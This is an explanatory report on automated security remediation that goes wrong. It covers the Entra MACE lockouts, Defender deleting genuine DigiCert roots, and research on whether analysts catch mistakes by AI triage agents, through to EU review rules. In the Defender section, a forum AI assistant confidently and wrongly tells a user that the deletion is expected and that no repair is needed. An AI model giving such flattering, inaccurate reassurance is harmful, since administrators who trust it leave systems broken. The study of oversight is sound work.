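Organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID to manage their employees' log-ins. The service assigns each account a risk level, and customers can write policies that block high-risk accounts or require a new password. An automatic lockout therefore results from both Microsoft's risk rating and a policy the customer set earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes the advisory in which Microsoft explained the incident. On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained refresh tokens for a small percentage of users. A refresh token lets a program stay signed in without asking for the password again. Microsoft normally logs only information about these tokens, not the tokens themselves. It fixed the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution, but in doing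 so accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had accessed the tokens without permission.

The article's author was also locked out. The author's audit log shows that at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, a Microsoft process added an application called MACE Credential Revocation to the organisation's account. At 05:01 the application invalidated the author's tokens. Entra then listed the author as a high-risk user because of "leaked credentials", and the author could not sign in to the messaging program Teams. The author suspected a false positive but reset the password, which restored access.

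#### The theory about a new application

Administrators who saw the MACE application appear minutes before the alerts blamed it. BleepingComputer (2025) later published Microsoft's explanation, but its first article attributed the lockouts to the launch of MACE as a new detector of leaked passwords and quoted an administrator who said a Microsoft engineer had confirmed this theory. The SANS Internet Storm Center repeated the theory in its podcast notes. Another customer was told that a regional outage was responsible, although nobody had reported one, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025).

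The two explanations overlap. Microsoft did not mention MACE in the quoted advisory, but the audit log shows that MACE invalidated the author's tokens, so Microsoft probably used it for the clean-up. If so, the administrators were right that MACE was involved but misunderstood its role, since Microsoft's explanation does not involve a new detector misjudging anyone's password.

Microsoft dated the alerts to between 4 and 9 am UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day later than the audit log did. Since 05:01 falls within those hours, the advisory may have given the wrong date. Microsoft promised affected customers a full review after its investigation.

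The number of people locked out is uncertain. One administrator wrote on Reddit that about a third of the accounts at his company were locked, and a security monitoring provider reported more than 20,000 notifications across its customers. These claims are unverified and came from people who had reason to be alarmed, and a notification does not necessarily mean that an account was locked. In the audit-log account, only one user was affected.

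#### Why the policies trusted the alert

In April 2025, customers received leaked-credentials alerts from Microsoft without any match between a stolen password and the user's current one. Microsoft's current documentation says the company issues this alert only after finding such a match, and describes it as "not a heuristic or probabilistic signal". An organisation that accepts this description has little reason to wait for human review, because the probability of a real leak seems close to 100%. Requiring 99% confidence before automatic remediation would not have helped, because the error was in the process that made the alerts seem certain.

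Other evidence did point to a mistake. The accounts that BleepingComputer described had no suspicious log-ins, used multi-factor authentication and did not appear in a public database of breaches. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts also hit people who signed in without passwords. A policy could have required a second sign of trouble, such as a log-in from an unusual place, before blocking anyone. That would have prevented these lockouts, but after a real leak it would let the attacker log in before the policy responded.

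Requiring a new password is a better compromise. It makes a stolen password useless, and a legitimate user who can reset it without help loses a few minutes. Users who can't would still need an administrator, which is a problem early on a holiday Saturday.

Microsoft would have done better to invalidate the tokens of ten affected users first and then check their accounts. The alerts seem to have appeared soon enough for a short pause to reveal them. Microsoft recommends trying policies first in "report-only" mode, a form of audit mode that blocks nobody, but this would probably not have helped here because the alerts worked normally until the day they failed.

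An administrator could reverse a lockout by selecting "Confirm User Safe" or resetting the password. Petri recommends checking when each account's risk level last changed, because clearing every account on the list could also clear one whose password really had leaked. An administrator must still be able to sign in to do this, so Microsoft advises customers to exclude their emergency administrator accounts from these policies.

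### Microsoft Defender: deleting certificates that Windows trusts

Windows keeps a list of root certificates from companies it trusts to vouch for websites and software. When someone opens a secure website, the computer checks that the site's certificate leads back to one of these roots through a chain of digital signatures. Without the root, a genuine site or program can look untrustworthy.

DigiCert issues digital certificates. In April 2026, an attacker posing as a customer sent its support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*. This gave the attacker the codes needed to obtain code-signing certificates, which mark a program as the work of a known publisher. By 17 April, DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates, 27 linked to the attacker and 33 as a precaution, according to company figures in Neowin's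 *Microsoft Defender flagging "Cerdigent" trojan malware on Windows 11, Server PCs worldwide* (2026). Criminals had used some of the revoked certificates to sign password-stealing malware. The breach did not affect DigiCert's root certificates.

On 30 April, Microsoft released a Defender update to detect malware it called "Cerdigent". The update mistakenly flagged two genuine root certificates, and Defender removed them from some computers. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), by Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, identifies the certificates as DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4.

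The detection's intended target is still somewhat uncertain. Notebookcheck reports that Microsoft wanted to catch malware signed with the stolen certificates and made the detection too broad, which fits the order of events. But iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026), published that week, reported that Microsoft had not yet explained what it was trying to do. The security researcher Florian Roth pointed out that the update came more than ten days after DigiCert revoked the last certificate, and wondered what mechanism Microsoft had intended.

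#### What users saw

Hussain (2026), in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, posted a log of the deletion on Microsoft's support forum. Defender's antivirus process had deleted the entries for both roots from the Windows registry, using the operating system's own privileges, and had recorded the outcome as a successful quarantine. A second thread, begun by Sandlund (2026), in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, ran at the same time. Together they show how people worked out what had happened:

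| Time (UTC), 3 May 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:34 | Sandlund asks whether the alert is a false positive |
| 11:53:56 | Hussain posts the log and asks for an explanation |
| 11:54:15 | The forum's AI assistant tells Hussain that the deletion is expected |
| 12:38 | A user compares one certificate's fingerprint with DigiCert's published list and finds that it is genuine |
| 14:03 | An administrator reports that two other security products have raised no alert |
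| 15:14 | A volunteer moderator reports that a new Defender update has fixed the problem |

The AI assistant took 19 seconds to tell Hussain, wrongly, that Defender was right to remove the certificates and that no further repair was necessary. It supported this with a technical explanation of why malware might tamper with certificates. The assistant had not deleted anything, but an administrator who believed it would have left the certificates missing. The person who found the mistake took 44 minutes and used a public list that Defender could have checked before removing the certificates.

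Some people were wrong too, including a user in Sandlund's thread who wrote that Microsoft was removing the certificates because attackers were exploiting them. More than ten readers marked that answer as helpful.

#### The harm and the repair

The scale of the harm is hard to judge. Notebookcheck describes widespread disruption and notes that virtually every Windows computer has these roots. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) says more cautiously that administrators reported removals in some cases. The notice from Azerbaijan warns of a risk to secure connections and software checks. At the least, IT teams had to spend part of a weekend working out whether they were under attack.

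Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, said that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically. Organisations that restrict updates had to check for themselves. triptotokyo-5840 (2026) reported in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* that the warning still appeared on 8 May with Defender up to date, though this may have been an old entry in Defender's history rather than a new detection.

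A test on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the error before release. Defender could also check each root against Microsoft's list of trusted roots before deleting it, and wait for approval if it finds a match. It would still delete fake roots installed by malware, because they would not be on the list. If a real root were compromised, removing it could affect so many websites and programs that people should make the decision anyway.

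### How the failures compare

| Mechanism | itch.io | Entra | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error copied to many targets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Action wider than the evidence | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Trusted signal with no second check | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Unread reply or appeal | Yes, according to Corcoran | No | No |

**Copied errors** are a reason to release to a small group first, but the test only works if that group includes computers or users the error affects. The Defender update affected certificates that almost every Windows computer has, so a test on almost any of them would have shown the problem. The Entra clean-up affected a small percentage of users. If that was 1%, a test on 100 users chosen at random would have a 37% chance of including none of them and finding nothing wrong. A test on ten users whose tokens Microsoft was actually invalidating would be much better.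 A cap on actions per hour or automatic rollback would limit the damage from whatever the test missed.

The registrar acted more broadly against itch.io than the evidence justified because it had no narrower action available. The Entra lockouts were unnecessary even by Microsoft's own account of the risk, which was that somebody might use a logged token. Microsoft had invalidated the tokens, so users only needed to sign in again. If Notebookcheck is right about the purpose of the detection, Defender responded to a problem with 60 code-signing certificates by removing two root certificates that far more certificates depend on.

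Copying errors and acting too widely can also occur together even when the original judgement is correct. iTnews reports that Windows updates from 14 April 2026 blocked a driver with a security flaw rated 9.3 out of 10. Several backup programs relied on the driver, and some of their users could no longer open backup images or had trouble restoring from them. The driver was vulnerable, so a more accurate detector would have blocked it too. Avoiding the disruption required finding out which programs used the driver before blocking it.

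**A second check** helps most if it is independent of the first. Suppose two security products each wrongly flag one harmless file in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless file only once in a million. The chance is much higher if both use threat intelligence from the same supplier. Requiring both to agree also misses more attacks. If each product catches 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will flag only 81%. A SOC could therefore investigate when either product raises an alert, but require both to agree before software deletes a system file.

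To avoid acting on **unread appeals**, a registrar could delay suspension until a person has read the domain owner's reply, but criminals would soon learn to reply to every notice. The registrar could limit the delay to a day or two for ordinary domains, and require a person's decision for any domain on which thousands of other people publish. Corcoran says his reply arrived days before the suspension, so even a slow reviewer would have had time to read it.

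The people involved also made mistakes, including perhaps whoever failed to read Corcoran's reply, and replacing the software with staff would not eliminate such mistakes. But in the Microsoft cases, automation increased the number of people affected before anyone could object.

### The missing denominator

These cases can't show how often automatic remediation goes wrong, because news reports cover only some of the mistakes and don't give the total number of automatic actions. The reports favour mistakes that affect many people at once, so a registrar wrongly suspending one bakery's domain probably wouldn't make the news.

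The published rates closest to this question measure other things, and none applies to itch.io's registrar or to a detection update. Microsoft's 99% covers automatic attack disruption, not Entra's alerts or Defender's antivirus updates. The Avalanche error rates come from a test in which people judged the hardest cases, and Sophos's miss rate is for closing alerts.

Even a correct rate could mislead, because errors often come in batches. Suppose a product takes 100,000 automatic actions in a year with 99% precision, meaning 1,000 are wrong. If a faulty update then causes 50,000 more wrong actions in one morning, the year's precision falls to 66% (99,000 correct out of 150,000). If the vendor counts the faulty update as a single mistake, precision stays at about 99%. Both calculations are defensible, so a buyer needs to know which one the vendor used. It would also be useful to know the size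 of the largest batch.

Systems may also record mistakes as correct actions. Defender logged the deletion of a genuine certificate as a successful quarantine. Entra accepts a secure password reset as a remedy for leaked credentials, so when the locked-out author reset a password after a false alarm, the system may have recorded the case the same way as a real leak. A vendor that counted false alarms only when administrators confirmed users as safe would miss every false alarm that ended in a reset. Rechecking a random sample of all automatic actions would catch some of these mistakes.

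The number of attacks that automation stopped is harder still to establish. If Entra blocks an account whose password really has leaked, nobody can be sure whether an attacker would have used the password, or whether multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker out. Researchers could compare the number of successful attacks at organisations that let the software act at once with the number at similar organisations that require approval. But organisations choose their own settings, and those that allow automatic action may differ in other ways, such as having fewer staff at night.

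Without that number, even a large failure is not enough to tell whether a policy is worthwhile. Suppose all 20,000 notifications in the Entra incident had been wrongful lockouts costing $200 each, a total of $4 million. If a stolen account costs $20,000 on average, the policies would have had to prevent 200 account thefts across those customers to break even. They might have done so within months or not at all. By the same calculation, a password change would be better than a block if the change prevented nearly as many thefts and cost legitimate users much less.

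## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Many safeguards against wrong automatic actions rely on a person, such as an analyst who approves an isolation, reads an appeal or checks a sample of closed alerts. These safeguards work only if that person notices when the software is wrong. The best trial of this with security analysts had mixed results.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine the case, evidence that doesn't come only from the software under review, the knowledge to interpret it, and the authority to refuse. SOCs often lack at least one of these. The nine people at NCSA would have had about 19 seconds per alert. Someone who reads only an agent's summary can't tell what the agent left out or made up, so the summary is not independent evidence.

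Reviewers often need local knowledge to catch the machine's mistakes. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. A reviewer who didn't know about the backups would have had little reason to disagree. Even analysts with formal authority to reject the machine's output will soon learn to approve it if they have to justify every rejection to a manager but never an approval.

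These weaknesses multiply, so review can miss more than half of the software's mistakes even when each step usually works. Suppose that when the software is wrong, the reviewer opens the evidence 80% of the time, the mistake is visible in the evidence in 80% of those cases, the reviewer recognises it in 80% of those, and then rejects the software's output in 90% of those. The reviewer stops only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 46% of the mistakes.

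### Trusting the software too much or too little

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people and describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as isolating a healthy laptop, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

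The opposite problem is undue distrust, which false alarms often cause. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews earlier studies in which people were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They followed roughly that share of the alarms. If alarms are right 75% of the time, someone who follows a random 75% of them makes the correct decision in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, whereas following every alarm would give 75%. Ignoring some alarms helps only if most of the ignored alarms are wrong, which requires some way to check them.

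The experiment had 51 usable participants, recruited at a university, who judged alerts about log-ins from two distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. The median share of escalations that were right was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. Most of this difference arose because the second group had fewer real alerts to find. Even if it had behaved exactly like the first group, its share would have fallen to about 39%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alerts correctly. The effect on speed was clearer, with the second group taking 21.4 seconds per alert and the first 15.6.

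### A trial with planted mistakes

Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent is a more direct test, because Bono planted wrong verdicts in it. Each of 167 professional analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with its reasons. A control group of 52 saw neither. The other 59 received their emails in an order set by the agent, without knowing it.

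The agent had judged every email correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and giving a plausible reason for each. Each analyst's 25 emails included two with reversed verdicts, a phishing email judged harmless and a harmless email judged malicious. Bono told the group that saw the verdicts that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" ones were correct.

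| Agent's verdict | Truth | Wrong decisions by analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong decisions by analysts who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Phishing | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Phishing | 46% | 17% |

The last row is strong evidence of automation bias. Analysts missed the phishing email almost three times as often when the agent called it harmless. Among the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, those who delegated more to language models worried less about false positives and more about misses.

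Bono found that wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect and concludes that analysts were not accepting them without checking. That is plausible, since the analysts also spent more time on malicious emails. But with about 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is roughly plus or minus 19 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

#### Should people check the harmless verdicts?

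Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges harmless, so no analyst reads them. Bono argues that this is the right arrangement because analysts who see a harmless verdict usually agree with it anyway. But even the analysts who were shown verdicts caught 54% of the wrong ones, and closing emails unread removes that check.

If the agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and 50 of them are phishing, then at the trial's rates, analysts who see the agent's verdicts would find 27 of the phishing emails and raise 133 false alarms. Analysts who don't see the verdicts would find about 42 and raise about 330 false alarms. At two minutes per email, either group would need about 33 hours. Many SOCs would reasonably decide that reviewing every email is too much work, but the figures support having analysts review a sample without seeing the verdicts.

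#### Did the analysts improve on the agent?

Microsoft's reported 77% improvement in accuracy comes from emails on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono also calculated results for an agent that finds 80% of phishing and is correct in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, rates close to Microsoft's internal measurements. With that agent, the improvement over unaided analysts falls to 48%.

| Who decides | Phishing found | "Malicious" verdicts that are right |
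|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 79% | 42% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 80% |
| Agent, with analysts checking its "malicious" verdicts | 70% | 88% |

The agent and analysts together are much better than analysts alone at avoiding false alarms, and the difference in phishing found is not statistically significant. Of every 100 emails the agent flags as malicious, 80 are phishing and 20 are false alarms. Analysts reviewing them would remove about 9 of the false alarms but also dismiss about 10 of the phishing emails. If missing a phishing email is worse than raising a false alarm, this review makes the results worse than the agent's alone.

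Real analysts might do better than the participants, who had only saved files and earned more for working fast, because analysts can search logs or phone the recipient. They might also do worse, because the planted mistakes were on emails that the agent had originally judged correctly, and an email that fools the agent may be harder for people too.

### Evidence from outside security

The results in other fields depend heavily on who takes part. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid people online to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weaker evidence of bias or none. Bono's analysts were also professionals doing a realistic task, yet their miss rate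 was 46%, so expertise may not solve the problem.

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on it than people who know nothing about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national-security context. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, automation bias appeared at low levels of knowledge, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Few of the participants were probably security analysts, but the results are a reason to test how newly trained reviewers respond to wrong advice.

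### What junior analysts check

Software can also guide a reviewer to the evidence without giving a verdict. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a commercial SOC that monitors a European university and smaller companies.

In the first experiment, five interns with about three months' experience investigated alerts while thinking aloud. Real attacks were too rare, so the researchers replayed network traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's sensors. This produced 22 attack alerts, and they added 178 ordinary ones. Two interns investigated each alert, making 400 investigations.

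The researchers then built an investigation tool whose tabs cover four kinds of information: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, which other alerts relate to it, what the affected computer was doing, and what evidence there is of an attack. The tool fills in some answers and offers ready-made searches for others. A year later, four different interns used it on 18 of the same alerts, again with two people per alert, for a total of 36 investigations.

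| Information gathered | Attack alerts, without tool | Attack alerts, with tool | Other alerts, without tool | Other alerts, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| Computer's activity | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence of attack | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

On attack alerts, interns with the tool also needed fewer steps, a median of 5.5 instead of 8. On the other alerts, the tool saved no steps, and interns sometimes kept looking after they had enough evidence to dismiss the alert. Kersten and colleagues therefore suggest automating the trivial alerts and keeping the tool for complicated ones.

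#### What nine interns can show

The test behind the fall from 8 steps to 5.5 treats all 400 investigations as independent, but they came from only five people, so the result looks more certain than it is. With the tool, each intern contributed a quarter of the data. One intern consistently checked an alert's relevance, and the totals would have been different if the SOC had hired two people with that habit. The two groups also worked a year apart, so differences between the people could explain part of the change.

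Small groups are better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring its size. Even trained analysts often skipped useful information. In 24 investigations, they gave a "404" error (the requested page did not exist) as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. The rise in relevance checks from 49% to 100% is too large to be due to chance alone. Part of it follows from the tool's design, however, because the tool displays that information automatically.

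The experiments measured how analysts gathered evidence but did not test whether they would reject a wrong verdict. More evidence probably does help. Kersten and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which following the four steps raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. At that rate, an analyst who was right 75% of the time would be right about 89% of the time.

### Do explanations help?

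An explanation could help a reviewer notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged four simulated alerts with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
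|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The third style might state that the alert would have ranked lower if the outside address had not been on a list of known threats. This style made participants work harder, and Rajhans suggests this encouraged them to analyse the alert. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

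The results do not show which explanation style is best for catching mistakes. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not report results separately for right and wrong advice or include a group without explanations. An explanation that persuaded everyone to follow the AI would also score well if the AI was usually right. Rajhans calls the findings preliminary because the sample was small.

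*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study of general tasks, shows why results for wrong advice need to be reported separately. People answered 122 low-confidence questions, of which the model had got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. The gain of 5.3 points on the questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant.

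*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the exact log entry makes checking that easy, but a reviewer who reads a fluent paragraph about how malware behaves still has to find out whether the malware is there. The screenshots that won over the university analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues were more like the link.

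Analysts also have to use the explanation. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a case where an explanation tool in live use attracted little interest and did not improve analysts' accuracy. It also cites research showing that generic explanations often don't meet analysts' needs when time is short.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

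A SOC can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this as one way to reduce over-reliance, but it does not remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

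The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). The denominator includes cases where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the chance that bad advice overturns a correct judgement must be higher. Time pressure did not change this rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Bono's trial had no group that decided first and then saw the machine's verdict, so the benefit of this method for security analysts is unknown. The method does record both judgements, so the SOC can send disagreements to a second analyst and later check which was right. Because every case needs a full investigation, the method is better suited to checking a sample of closed alerts or deciding whether to shut down a server than to handling thousands of routine cases.

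### Losing practice

Reviewers may become less competent if software takes over the routine work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the most but learned the least. Neither source followed security analysts over time, so the size of any loss of competence in a SOC is unknown.

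Some indirect evidence suggests that practice matters. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than more experienced analysts, after adjusting for the effect of the agent. He thinks this is because junior analysts sort reported emails every day. Kersten and colleagues found that interns relied on memory for information about related alerts in 22% of investigations, for instance by recognising an attack "which happens quite often". If software closes all the common alerts, new analysts will have fewer chances to learn to recognise them.

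The head of security at one large company told the interviewers for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* that having searches written automatically was helpful because "I don't need any technical knowledge". A manager may not need it, but an analyst who can't read a search can't tell whether it covered the wrong hour or machine. Mistakes of this kind led agents to dismiss real attacks in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. The same head of security said a language model had made training new staff much faster, so the technology could build skills as well as weaken them. A SOC could protect skills by giving analysts a share of the routine alerts to investigate unaided, which could also serve as an audit.

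### How to audit closed alerts

In the basic audit, people investigate a random sample of closed alerts and count the misses. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of *n* is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with a sample with no misses. For small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*.

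| Sample with no misses | 95% upper bound | Possible misses in 100,000 closures | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2,500 |

Finding no misses in a sample of 300 closures is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1%, or 1,000 misses among 100,000 closures. If the sample contains one miss, the best estimate is 0.33% and the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound tenfold requires reviewing ten times as many closures.

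The table assumes that the auditor recognises every miss. If auditors perform like Bono's analysts who saw a wrong harmless verdict, they will recognise only 54% of misses, and the bound for 300 clean samples rises from 1% to nearly 2%. If they perform like the control group, which recognised 83%, the bound would be 1.2%. An auditor who knows that every alert in the pile was closed also knows the software's verdict, even if it is hidden. Mixing in alerts that the software escalated solves this.

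#### Looking where misses are likely

Targeted sampling finds more misses for the same effort. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 closures scored just below the cut-off and 1% of them are misses, while the other 98,000 have a miss rate of 0.01%. That makes about 30 misses in total. An auditor who reads 300 alerts at random will find 0.09 misses on average, compared with three if all 300 come from the group just below the cut-off.

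The three misses do not mean that 1% of all closures are wrong. To estimate the overall rate, the SOC has to multiply each group's miss rate by its share of all closures and add the results. It also needs a random sample of the closures it did not target, because the software may give confident but wrong scores to alerts that nobody thought risky. Besides alerts with scores near the cut-off, good targets for review include alerts on critical machines, new types of alert and large clusters, where a few random samples can easily miss an exception.

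A SOC can also work backwards from every confirmed attack and check whether the software closed earlier alerts from the same machine or account. This takes little work and finds misses that caused harm, but it doesn't reveal attacks that remain undiscovered.

### Planted tests

Real misses are too rare to measure a reviewer's performance, but a SOC can use planted tests, which are cases to which it already knows the answer. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC and scoring separately whether analysts identify the attack and how well they investigate it. It includes a comparison of two configurations that differed only in the number of irrelevant alerts, designed to test whether the method could detect the effect of a small change.

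Replaying an attack into the sensors, as at Kersten's SOC, tests the whole chain, including whether the software closes the alert before anyone sees it. A SOC also needs to test the reviewer alone by reversing a verdict, as in Bono's trial, because it could pass the first test if the software worked and the reviewer did nothing. It should block any real remediation that either test might trigger.

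If a team catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Frequent tests also make mistakes more common than usual, which may keep analysts more alert. Analysts who learn to recognise the tests will score well without reviewing properly. In the false-alarm experiment, the researchers planted two alerts containing direct instructions on what to answer and discarded the results of a participant who got one wrong. This kind of check can show whether someone is reading at all, but a reviewer could easily pass it and still miss a subtle attack.

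### When the person makes the mistake

Human reviewers can also make mistakes. On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare operator was handling a routine report about a phishing site stored on R2, the company's file-storage service. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the operator disabled the gateway for all R2 requests instead of the site's storage. All R2 operations failed for 59 minutes, and several other Cloudflare services also failed. No stored files were lost, but some customers lost log records.

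| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | The operator disables the gateway |
| 08:14 | Requests to R2 begin to fail |
| 08:42 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 08:46 | They try to restore the gateway, but their administration tool depends on R2 |
| 08:57 | A team with deeper access begins the repair |
| 09:13 | The main outage ends |

Cloudflare blames the outage on human error and insufficient safeguards. Its abuse-handling system could not recognise the company's own production accounts, so it did not block the action, and it had no direct way to undo it afterwards. An undo function that worked without R2 might have ended the outage nearly half an hour earlier.

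The company has since blocked such actions against internal accounts. It also planned to require a second person's approval when an investigator wants to go beyond the action the system recommends. This suggests that the operator had gone beyond the recommendation, although the post-mortem does not say so directly. If so, the ability to overrule the software, which reviewers need to catch its mistakes, also allowed the operator's mistake.

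Human decisions therefore need some of the same safeguards as automatic ones, including lists of protected systems and a reliable way to undo an action. A second approver would help most if the screen showed that the action would disable storage for every customer, because an approver who saw only "phishing report: disable" might have agreed.

### Has review become a formality?

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If the software is right 99% of the time, they should approve about 99% of its proposals. To judge reviewers by their approval rate, the SOC needs an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed isolations are mistaken and reviewers refuse five. Even if all five refusals are correct, the reviewers have caught only 10% of the mistakes.

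Review times can be just as misleading. In Bono's trial, the group with verdicts took an average of 50.5 minutes to review the 25 emails and the control group took 56.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The published table labels these times as seconds per email, but its figures are consistent only as minutes for the whole queue.) A manager who looked only at the average time would have seen little change and would not have noticed that analysts with verdicts missed far more of the phishing that the agent had called harmless.

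Analysts given verdicts spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one, while the control group spent 1.9 and 2.4. The verdicts seem to have moved attention away from the emails where a missed threat could be, although the reduction for harmless emails was not statistically significant by itself. A SOC can compare its own review times by verdict and by the seriousness of the proposed action.

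Very short review times are stronger evidence that a reviewer hasn't checked an alert properly. Participants in the false-alarm experiment needed 15 to 21 seconds per alert with all the facts on one page, and still got a quarter of them wrong. A reviewer who approves a server shutdown in three seconds can't have examined the logs. A quick decision may be justified for routine alerts, since an experienced analyst can tell at a glance that last night's backup caused the alert.

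Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before deciding. This would expose approvals made without looking at any evidence, but an analyst who knows about the record can open a page without reading it. A test with planted mistakes is harder to pass by clicking without reading. If analysts approve nearly all the planted mistakes, the SOC should treat the actions they review as automatic and set its confidence thresholds and hourly caps accordingly.

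## What do laws and official guidance require of human review?

Few binding rules require a person to approve an automatic removal, lockout or isolation before it happens. European Union (EU) law mostly requires companies to explain these decisions and, in some cases, to let a person reconsider them afterwards. Government cyber agencies recommend human approval for actions with serious effects, but their advice is not legally binding.

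### Removing a site or its content

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to companies that carry or store other people's information for users in the EU, wherever they are based. Its widest category, intermediaries, includes domain name registrars and registries. Hosts are intermediaries that store users' content. Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, are hosts that also spread that content to the public. A company that only rents out server space for websites is usually a host but not a platform.

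| DSA article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | All intermediaries | Give users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools |
| 14 | All intermediaries | Describe any algorithmic decisions and human review in the terms of service |
| 15 | All intermediaries except small companies | Report yearly on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate |
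| 16 | Hosts, including platforms | Tell the person who reported content if software handled the report |
| 17 | Hosts, including platforms | Give the affected user reasons, including any use of automated means |
| 20 | Platforms except small companies | Handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff |

A small company has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

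The error rate in Article 15 is close to the figure missing from Cloudflare's tables, unless a provider counts as errors only the decisions it reversed on appeal.

Under Article 17, a host must send its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect, so it doesn't have to warn the owner first. The reasons must cover the facts, the rule the content broke and the ways to challenge the decision. A host has to give them only to its own users. A security vendor whose firewalls block a bakery's site probably doesn't have to give the bakery an explanation, because the bakery is not its customer.

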